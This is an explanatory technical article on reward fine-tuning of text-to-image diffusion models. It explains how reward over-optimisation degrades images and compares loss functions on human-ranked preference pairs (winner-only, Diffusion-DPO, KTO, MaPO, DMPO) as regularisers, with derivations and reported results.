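# Human preference pairs as a regulariser in reward fine-tuning of text-to-image diffusion models

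## Reward fine-tuning and why it needs a restraint

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. Developers first train it on very large collections of captioned web images. This teaches it what such images look like, but users often want something different. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists wrong object counts, wrong colours and blurry or distorted pictures among the usual complaints.

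Reward fine-tuning is a further round of training meant to fix this. A separate network, the reward model, scores each image, given its prompt, as an estimate of how much people would like it, and training adjusts the diffusion model so that its images score higher. If this training goes on long enough, the images score very well but people dislike them. One remedy is to add a second loss, computed on images that people have ranked.

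### How a diffusion model learns to remove noise

The basic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 on a fixed schedule. Ho and colleagues set $T = 1000$. On their schedule the original image enters the last mixture with a weight of about 0.006, so $x_T$ is noise for all practical purposes. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives the mixture, the step number and (in a text-to-image model) the prompt $c$, and must predict the noise that went in. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction:

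$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right\|^2\right]$$

Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly, often for about 50 steps. At each step the sampler removes part of the predicted noise and, in the original version, adds a little fresh noise. Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ whose mean depends on the network. Models such as Stable Diffusion do all this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less compute.

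The denoising loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the model's log-likelihood. Ho and colleagues found that training on the exact bound gave better likelihoods, but training on the denoising loss gave much better images. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the denoising loss lowered the FID score, an error measure for generated images, from 13.51 to 3.17. The link to likelihood still holds roughly, and the rest of the subject relies on it. Lowering the denoising loss on a chosen set of images makes the model more likely to produce images like them.

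### How human choices become a score

Annotators see two images for one prompt and choose one. The result is a preference pair, with a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$. To turn many such choices into a score $r(x,c)$, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\right]\right)}$$

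Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. Suppose the network gives the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted chance that a person picks the winner is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the network had scored them the other way round, the predicted chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17, so the update would push harder to correct the order. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

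ImageReward, a well-known reward model, was trained on 137,000 pairs of expert judgements, according to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024). Two others, HPSv2 and PickScore, were made by fine-tuning CLIP, an image-and-text network, on human preferences.

A reward model can fit annotated pairs well and still have large blind spots. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had visible defects such as warped objects. The human preference score HPS ranked the clean image first in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%. A predictor of aesthetic quality scored 42%, so it preferred the defective image more often than not. The set is small and purpose-built, and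 it provides little evidence of how these scores perform on ordinary images, but the results show that a generator can produce warped objects without receiving a lower reward.

### Two ways to raise the reward

If the reward model is differentiable, the most direct method is to send its gradient back through the sampling process. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, treat the whole path from noise to image to score as one long computation and maximise

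$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\right]$$

by gradient ascent. Their method, DRaFT, has to differentiate through up to 50 calls of a large network. To fit this in memory, they store only the input of each step and recompute the rest, and they train small low-rank additions to the weights (LoRA) in place of the weights themselves. Full backpropagation turned out to be a poor choice anyway, because the gradients could explode. Stopping the gradient after the last $K$ sampling steps worked better, and $K=1$ gave the most reward for the compute. An earlier method, ReFL, breaks off sampling at a random late step, predicts the clean image in one jump and scores the prediction.

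Policy-gradient methods need only the scores. They treat each denoising step as an action and the finished image's reward as the payoff, and then make the steps that led to high scores more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

Policy-gradient fine-tuning works with any reward, including an object detector's output or whether a program passes or fails. However, its gradient estimates are noisy and it needs many more samples. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a policy-gradient baseline.

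The policy-gradient variant behind much recent work is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images, and each image's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two higher-reward images more likely and the other two less likely. Within each update, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the model that generated the samples, but small changes can still add up over many updates. Many newer image models sample deterministically, which leaves no step probabilities to adjust, so versions of GRPO for these models add noise to the sampling.

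### What over-optimisation looks like

Reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality that people see falls. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward with five methods and had people compare the results. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward on test prompts, 1.29, but came fourth in human preference. A method that only reweights images from the original model reached 0.44 and came second. Zhang and colleagues' own policy-gradient method reached 0.85 and came first. They suggest that backpropagation is more prone to hacking because it has direct access to the reward model's gradient. This is a hypothesis, because the five methods differ in many other ways and the team re-implemented the competing ones itself.

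Several signs are visible to the naked eye:

- Saturated colour. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS and got vivid, over-saturated pictures. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, but Clark and colleagues saw the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic.
- High-frequency texture. The ReFL images that Zhang and colleagues show are crowded with fine detail that on inspection is noise.
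- One repeated style. In DRaFT runs on an aesthetic score, images first improved and then converged on nearly the same picture. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026), in *HyperAlign*, note that two GRPO-type methods drifted towards a single style or even a single face.
- Ignored prompts. *PRDP* (2024) describes a policy-gradient run on 45 animal names with an aesthetic predictor as the reward. After 250 epochs without a restraint, the model produced similar images whatever the animal.
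- Broken structure, such as duplicated limbs or a human body fused with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues found these under every reward they tried, including a combination of HPS with an object detector.

The signs mostly depend on what the particular reward leaves out. The aesthetic predictor in the animal experiment never receives the prompt, so ignoring the prompt does not lower the reward. HPS gives higher scores to striking colour, and training on it makes images too colourful. Other reward models will have different gaps, so nobody can list all the signs in advance.

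Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, divide the damage from reward fine-tuning into semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, where the images for a prompt become alike. Either can develop gradually. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares models only at equal reward because reward hacking intensifies as optimisation continues.

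### The usual restraint: a KL penalty

The standard precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge the fine-tuned model for moving away from it:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the fine-tuned model's own samples, a direction known as reverse KL. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the reference model counts against reward. The probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is hard to compute, so in practice, as in the objective that Kang and colleagues use, the penalty is a sum over denoising steps. Each term compares two Gaussians and, if their variances are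 equal, is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. The sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images.

The best possible solution has a closed form:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{e^{r(x,c)/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(c) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. Training cannot change the first part, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

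The ideal result of KL-penalised training is the reference model with its images reweighted by their reward. If the reference model produces two images equally often and one scores 0.2 higher, the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the higher-scoring one $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 55. The factor is the same whether the extra 0.2 comes from a better composition or from a lurid sky that the reward model scores highly. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference, but it carries no information about which high-scoring images people would choose.

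Experiments on KL penalties have given mixed results. In *PRDP*, the penalty reduced the collapse in the animal experiment. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that it mostly slowed training, and that reward hacking was similar with and without it at equal reward.

### Adding the human choices as a second loss

The alternative puts human-ranked images into the training itself:

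$$\min_\theta\;\; L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[r(x,c)\right] + \lambda\,L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the reward loss on images that the model generates during training. The preference term, $L_{\text{pref}}$, is any loss on images that people have ranked, and $\lambda$ is its weight. In the simplest version, $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the denoising loss on the winners alone. Pairwise losses such as Diffusion-DPO also use the losers.

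Zhang and colleagues trained with a similar objective. They added the ordinary denoising loss on 12 million web images that an aesthetic predictor had rated above 6. Without this loss, their model produced grainy artefacts and less realistic pictures. No person had ranked those images, so the result supports anchoring a model to real data in general but does not show what human ranking adds. Xie and colleagues combine a reward with images that people preferred.

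Human preference pairs can be useful again during fine-tuning, even though the reward model was trained on such pairs, because the two signals apply to different images. The reward model scores any image, including images unlike any that annotators saw, where its scores are extrapolations. If those scores are high, optimisation pushes the diffusion model towards such images. A preference term is computed only on images that people judged, so the diffusion model cannot lower this loss by exploiting a flaw in a scoring network. However, the term affects newly generated images only indirectly, through weights that all images share. A KL penalty measures drift on the new images themselves, but it reflects human taste only as far as the reference model has absorbed it.

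It is therefore unclear which of the two restrains the model better, and finding out requires experiments that compare them at equal reward. The effectiveness of a preference term is probably limited by how well the ranked data cover the prompts used and the kinds of image produced during training. For example, ranked portraits and landscapes may do little to restrain a model whose reward is pushing it towards garbled street signs.

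## Choosing the loss on the human pairs

A preference term restrains the model only if it rises when the reward pushes the model towards images that people would reject. The two common forms are the winner-only loss and a pairwise loss, usually Diffusion-DPO, which trains the model to favour each winner over the matching loser. Researchers have mostly tested these losses without also maximising a reward, so their results show how each loss changes a model by itself. How well each would restrain a model during reward fine-tuning is largely inferred from the formulas.

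### The winner-only loss

The winner-only loss is the ordinary denoising loss with winners as the training images:

$$L_{\text{win}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x^w),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c)\right\|^2\right]$$

It fits the model to the distribution of preferred images. Call that distribution $p_w$. Its KL divergence from the model splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\left[\log p_w(x\mid c)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_w}\left[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right]$$

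Training cannot change the first part, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood of the winners. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer et al., 2025), a paper on text-to-music generation, uses the same identity. The denoising loss then stands in for the negative log-likelihood, as it does in ordinary diffusion training.

This KL averages over the data, so it is a forward KL, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the model's own samples. A forward KL penalises a model heavily if it stops producing some kind of winner, but only lightly if it produces extra bad images. If a model matches the winners perfectly in 90% of its samples and produces bad images in the other 10%, the divergence is only about 0.1. If it instead gives a tenth of the winners a thousandth of their proper probability, and spreads the rest over the other winners, the divergence is about 0.6.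 In principle, then, the winner-only loss should prevent collapse into one style better than it prevents occasional broken images.

The loss does not depend on the rejected images, so the model gets no information about why the preferred ones won. The better of two bad images counts as much as the better of two good ones, and the model also learns to reproduce the bad image's faults.

Whether training on winners alone helps depends on how good the winners are compared with what the model already makes. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, using training pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, a public set of images that users ranked. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score rose from −0.05 to 0.17 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.66 with winner-only training. On SDXL, it rose from 0.90 to 1.02 with Diffusion-DPO but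 fell to 0.85 with winner-only training. Winner-only training lowered all five of the paper's automatic scores on SDXL.

Other teams' results also favour winner-only training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five scoring models. Winner-only training won 76.8% of the time, and the team's own run of Diffusion-DPO won 69.4%. For SDXL, *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports that winner-only training lowered the human preference score HPS from 30.0 to 29.6, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 31.1.

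Many Pick-a-Pic winners are probably better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes but no better than what SDXL makes. These scores are all automatic, and one of them, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, so they are weak evidence about what people would see. But their direction is consistent. In reward fine-tuning, if the winners are worse than the model's own images, a winner-only term lowers quality even when the reward causes no problems.

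### Deriving Diffusion-DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, starts from the KL-regularised objective. The best model for a reward $r$ is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

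Every model is therefore the optimum for some reward, and one can read that reward off by comparing the model with the reference. This is the implicit reward. DPO puts the model being trained, $p_\theta$, in the place of $p^*$ and adjusts it until its implicit reward predicts the human choices. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(x,c)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of an image and the reference model's. The loss is then

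$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho_\theta(x^w,c) - \rho_\theta(x^l,c)\right]\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. No separate reward model is necessary.

A language model can compute these probabilities directly. A diffusion model cannot, because the probability of a finished image is a sum over every denoising path that could have led to it. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, gets round this by defining the reward on a whole path $x_{0:T}$, from noise to image, and by measuring the KL divergence between paths, as the usual KL penalty does. The prompt $c$ drops out of the notation from here on:

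$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x^w_0,\,x^l_0)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)\right]$$

The inner average covers the paths the current model could have taken to the two given images. Three more steps make the loss usable.

1. **Take one step at a time.** The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Moving the average outside therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. A path's log-ratio is the sum of $T$ step log-ratios, or $T$ times their average, so one random step is enough for each update. *PopAlign* (2024) gives this intermediate form:

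$$L(\theta) \le -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta T\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \beta T\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right)\right]$$

2. **Replace the model's paths with ordinary noising.** Nobody can easily sample the paths by which the model would have reached a particular image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the image, exactly as in ordinary training. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out this substitution and the Jensen step separately.

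3. **Turn probabilities into errors.** Under the noising process $q$, the average log-ratio at a step is the difference between two KL divergences, one from $q$ to the reference model and one from $q$ to the trained model. Each compares two Gaussians and comes down to a squared error in the predicted noise. (This average can stay inside $\sigma$, which only tightens the bound.) Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, write out all four divergences, two for each image.

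Write $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ for the trained model's error on a noised image and $e_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error. The final loss is

$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\kappa\left[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)\right]$$

The scale factor $\kappa$ combines $\beta$, $T$ and a noise-level weight that most implementations hold constant. Each update noises the winner and the loser to the same level and runs both networks on both images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends using the same noise $\epsilon$ for both images, which makes the difference between them less variable.

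The second step is the least secure, because replacing the model's own paths with ordinary noising gives an approximation rather than a guaranteed upper bound. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this substitution introduces large errors. It instead recovers a path for each image by running a deterministic sampler backwards, and reports that training converges more than twice as fast.

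### A reference model is already inside the loss

Diffusion-DPO is only partly an alternative to KL regularisation, because its derivation begins with the KL-penalised objective and its final loss keeps the reference model and the strength $\beta$. With a higher $\beta$, the loss reaches its minimum at a smaller departure from the reference. If people would choose a certain winner 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. This requires an error gap of 0.0085 with $\kappa = 100$ and 0.00085 with $\kappa = 1000$.

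In practice, each pair usually has a single recorded choice, which amounts to assuming that everyone agreed. The loss on such a pair has no minimum, because widening the gap between the preferred and rejected images always lowers it further. The flattening of the loss curve, the learning rate and the number of steps then limit the drift.

The frozen reference does restrain the model. In the conference version of their paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with the current model every 32 training steps. The margin between winners and losers grew, but so did the prediction error, and eventually the model could no longer produce plausible images. They prevented this by no longer replacing the reference once it had drifted a set distance from the original model.

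Diffusion-DPO differs from an ordinary KL penalty in two ways. Like any preference term, it is computed only on ranked images, so it does not measure drift on new ones. It also depends only on the difference between winner and loser. An experiment that compares Diffusion-DPO with a KL penalty therefore compares two ways of using a reference model. The winner-only loss contains no reference model, so it is the cleaner test of what human-chosen images add.

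### How the loss can fall while winners get worse

The table gives the loss on one example pair for four possible states of the trained model. The reference model's error is 0.100 for both images, and $\kappa = 100$.

| State of the trained model | Winner error | Loser error | Diffusion-DPO loss | Winner-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.693 | 0.100 |
| Loser spoiled, winner slightly worse | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.341 | 0.101 |
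| Both images better | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.513 | 0.095 |
| Both images much worse | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.341 | 0.300 |

In the second row, the winner's error has risen by 0.001 and the loser's by 0.010. The gap is −0.009, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.9, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.9) = 0.341$. The loss has halved even though the model now denoises the preferred image worse than it did at the start.

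In the third row, the model has improved on both images, and more on the winner. Most people would want this model, yet its Diffusion-DPO loss is higher than that of the model in the second row. The last row is the most worrying if the loss is meant to act as a restraint. The model's errors have tripled on both images, but the loss is exactly the same as in the second row, because adding the same amount to both errors doesn't change it. If optimising the reward damages winners and losers equally, a Diffusion-DPO term does not oppose the damage, and if it damages losers somewhat more, the term falls.

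The model can also widen the gap more by raising the loser's error than by lowering the winner's. The winner's error cannot go below zero, so lowering it from 0.100 adds at most 0.100 to the gap, while the loser's error has no upper limit. A term that the model can satisfy by raising the loser's error is a weak regulariser, because low loss doesn't imply that the model can still make the images people chose.

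Fu and colleagues observed the failure when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The errors on winners and losers both rose, while the margin between them moved in the intended direction. In longer runs, HPS and PickScore climbed at first and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed over-saturated colour and texture artefacts. These are also familiar signs of reward over-optimisation, although the training used no reward model.

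Their explanation concerns the two gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's error with respect to the weights. A small update of size $\eta$ that lowers the first error and raises the second, with strength $s$ on the loser, changes the winner's error by about

$$\Delta e^w \approx -\eta\left(\|g_w\|^2 - s\,g_w^\top g_l\right)$$

The winner gets worse whenever $s\,g_w^\top g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer.

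Fu and colleagues also use a simpler test with gradients taken at the network's output, where a gradient's length is proportional to the square root of the error. Under this test, with $s=1$, the winner in the second row of the table gets worse if the cosine between the two gradients is above 0.96. If the loser's error were 0.200, a cosine above 0.71 would be enough. So raising the loser's error makes further damage to the winner more likely.

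*DenseDPO* (2025), a paper on video models, offers the related explanation that the loss pushes the model away from all of a losing image, even if only one hand is ruined and the rest is fine. A test on the image generator Flux-dev blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of an image's compressed representation and examined the signal the image gives as a loser. Heavier blur produced a stronger push towards higher error in the undamaged area. The blur was artificial and no person ranked the images, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how often the effect matters in human data.

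Losers can still be useful. If annotators often rejected images for lurid colour, and the reward model scores lurid colour highly, the losers contain direct evidence of this disagreement that the winner-only loss ignores. The difficulty is using that evidence while keeping the model close to the winners.

### Holding the errors down

Baidu's image generator ERNIE-Image, released with open weights in 2026, does this by adding the denoising error itself to the loss. In Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) the full objective is

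$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{win}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell^{\text{win}}\right] + \lambda_{\text{lose}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell^{\text{lose}}\right]$$

where $\ell = \|v_\theta(x_t,t) - v_t\|^2$. ERNIE-Image predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between noise and image, but this error plays the same part as the noise error above. The settings are $\beta = 0.05$, $\lambda_{\text{win}} = 0.35$ and $\lambda_{\text{lose}} = 0.15$. Baidu explains that with DPO alone the model can exploit the unbounded squared error by inflating it on rejected images, which often makes the model's internal representations collapse.

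The anchor on losers trains the model to denoise images that people rejected, but it also counteracts the DPO term, which favours a higher error on those images. For each unit of added error on the loser, the DPO term lowers the loss by at most $\beta$, or 0.05, while the anchor raises it by 0.15. Raising the loser's error therefore always increases the total loss, provided both terms measure error on the same scale, as they do in the formulas. At the start of training, the net weight is 0.375 on the winner's error and 0.125 on the loser's, so the objective amounts to denoising both images, with three times the weight on the one that people preferred.

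The weights do not transfer to other scales. With $\kappa = 100$, as in the table, a loser anchor of 0.15 would outweigh the DPO part only once the gap reached 0.065, about seven times the gap in the spoiled example. Published values of $\beta$ also vary enormously. Baidu used 0.05, while Hong, Paul and colleagues used 2,500 for Diffusion-DPO, following the original paper. Part of the difference may be due to units, because code that sums the squared error over a whole compressed image needs a far smaller $\beta$ than code that averages it. Comparing gradient sizes is therefore a safer way to set anchor weights than copying the numbers.

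Baidu describes the loss without an ablation, so the evidence for these anchors is the reasoning behind them and their use in a large released model. Baidu also reports that a few DPO steps were enough, and a short run gives the model less time to exploit the loss.

Other ways of protecting the winner do have comparisons behind them. Fu and colleagues shrink the loser's gradient whenever it would harm the winner. Their method, SDPO, multiplies it by

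$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g_w\|^2}{g_w^\top g_l}$$

limited to between 0 and 1, with $s_{\text{safe}} = 1$ when the gradients do not conflict. The safety margin $\mu$ was 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL. Gradients at the network's output are good enough for the calculation, and the extra time was negligible (184 seconds per training step against 183). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the change raised Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62, still slightly below the 0.66 of winner-only training. On SDXL it raised the score from 1.02 to 1.03, well above winner-only training at 0.85.

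Fu and colleagues also tested their own implementation of DPOP, a language-model method that penalises any loss of likelihood on the winner. It beat plain Diffusion-DPO on all five scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both results suggest that protecting the winner fixes much of what is wrong with Diffusion-DPO on a weaker model. It is unknown whether this protection still works when a reward gradient is also changing the weights. SDPO checks only for conflict between the winner and the loser, so a reward could still raise the winner's error. An anchor loss would resist that increase whatever its cause.

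### Single-image labels

Many services collect likes and dislikes, not comparisons. Diffusion-KTO, from Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, needs only a label on each image. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q_{\text{ref}}\right)\right)\right]$$

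where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The baseline $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference on unrelated images. The function $U$ turns a gain or loss into a utility. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues tried several shapes and got the best results from the S-shaped logistic function, which is steep around zero and flat at both ends.

To test Diffusion-KTO on Pick-a-Pic v2, its developers split the pairs into single images. They labelled the 237,530 images that had won at least once as liked and the other 690,538 as disliked. In a user study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those from winner-only training and from Diffusion-DPO. Automatic comparisons by other teams are less favourable. In Fu and colleagues' evaluation, winner-only training scored higher than Diffusion-KTO on all five measures, and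 Kang, Lim and colleagues found the two almost level on Pick-a-Pic prompts, at 76.8% and 76.5%. The user study is the better kind of evidence, but the winner-only baselines came from different training runs, and the ranking may depend on how well each team tuned them.

The flat ends of $U$ matter more for regularisation. They limit the gain from making a disliked image less likely, which is an advantage over Diffusion-DPO. But they also leave almost no gradient from a liked image once the model has become very unlikely to produce it. If a reward has already moved the model a long way, this loss therefore weakens when a regulariser should get stronger. The gradient of the plain denoising loss instead grows with the error.

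### Doing without a reference model

A frozen reference takes memory. It can also hinder learning from the pairs, a problem that Hong, Paul and colleagues call reference mismatch. The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on how much more strongly the trained model favours the winner over the loser than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives the winner a log-probability 10 lower than the loser's because the winner is pixel art, which the model seldom makes. A trained model that reduces the gap to 8 has a lower loss but still favours the loser. If the reference already strongly favours the winner, further training may add little.

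Their method, MaPO (margin-aware preference optimisation), drops the reference:

$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = L_{\text{win}} + \beta\,L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\left(T\left[\phi(x^w) - \phi(x^l)\right]\right)$$

The score $\phi = e/(\exp(e)-1)$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the model's weighted denoising error $e$ grows. Increasing the error on a loser therefore brings less benefit the larger that error already is, and the first term, the winner-only loss, penalises any increase in the winner's error.

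Hong, Paul and colleagues built two test sets of 1,000 pairs each with a deliberate mismatch. In one, SDXL generated the winners from prompts for cartoons or pixel art and the losers from prompts for realism. In the other, the losers came from prompts for sexual content. As the judge, GPT-4o preferred MaPO to both Diffusion-DPO and winner-only training in at least 73% of the style comparisons and 87% of the safety comparisons. No person ranked the training images or judged the results, so these tests show that MaPO can learn a large change of style, but not whether it can learn human taste.

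Human votes also provide some evidence for MaPO. In June 2024, a MaPO model trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 ranked 7th of 25 models on Imgsys, a public leaderboard based on anonymous votes. Plain SDXL ranked 18th and its Diffusion-DPO version 20th. MaPO also cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%.

The case for dropping the reference model is weaker in reward fine-tuning than these results suggest. A reference model limits sudden changes of style, which is a drawback when the developer wants the new style but useful when the change comes from a flaw in the reward. MaPO keeps the model close to the winning images, but it doesn't protect abilities that the ranked images don't involve. A developer who chooses MaPO would probably also want a separate KL penalty, which uses some of the memory that MaPO saves.

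### Does Diffusion-DPO average over modes?

Li, Xu and colleagues object to Diffusion-DPO on different grounds. They argue that it approximately minimises the forward KL from the ideal preference-optimised model to the trained one. A forward KL penalises the model for missing anything the ideal model would produce, so a network with limited capacity spreads that capacity over every kind of preferred image. If some people like crisp line drawings and others like soft watercolours, the model may produce a diluted blend of the two. Their method, DMPO, instead minimises the reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on the main kinds of preferred image.

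The proof extends the loss from pairs to many samples per prompt and assumes that those samples come from the reference model, whereas Pick-a-Pic images come from several generators. The argument also depends on limited model capacity, because with unlimited capacity the two objectives have the same solution. Li, Xu and colleagues report gains in both human and automatic evaluations. In Fu and colleagues' reimplementation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO matched Diffusion-DPO on PickScore and raised ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.32, but the winner's error drifted upwards under DMPO as well. Adding SDPO's protection of the winner raised ImageReward much further, to 0.71, so damage to the winners seems to have been the bigger problem on this model.

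It may be desirable anyway for the regulariser to cover many kinds of image. Reward maximisation tends to push a model towards one style, and a preference term that also concentrates on a few kinds of image would do little to stop it.

### Which form to choose

When the term is mainly meant to stop drift, the winner-only loss is the sensible default, provided the winners are at least as good as the model's own images. It is the simplest form, needs no second network, and rises whenever the model gets worse at denoising what people chose. Xie and colleagues' HyperAlign uses it this way. Losers are worth adding when they show the faults that the reward encourages, but the loss should then include some protection for the winners. With any pairwise loss, the winner's error is worth plotting separately, because the combined loss can hide a rise in it. No experiment has yet compared all these forms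 alongside the same reward, so the choices in the table are based on the formulas and on tests without a reward.

| Situation | Form to use | Why | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winners are better than the model's own images | Winner-only loss | It rises whenever the error on winners rises | It ignores what people rejected |
| The model already matches the winners, and the losers show faults to avoid | Diffusion-DPO with anchor losses | It uses the contrast and still holds the errors down | The anchor weights depend on the scale of the DPO part |
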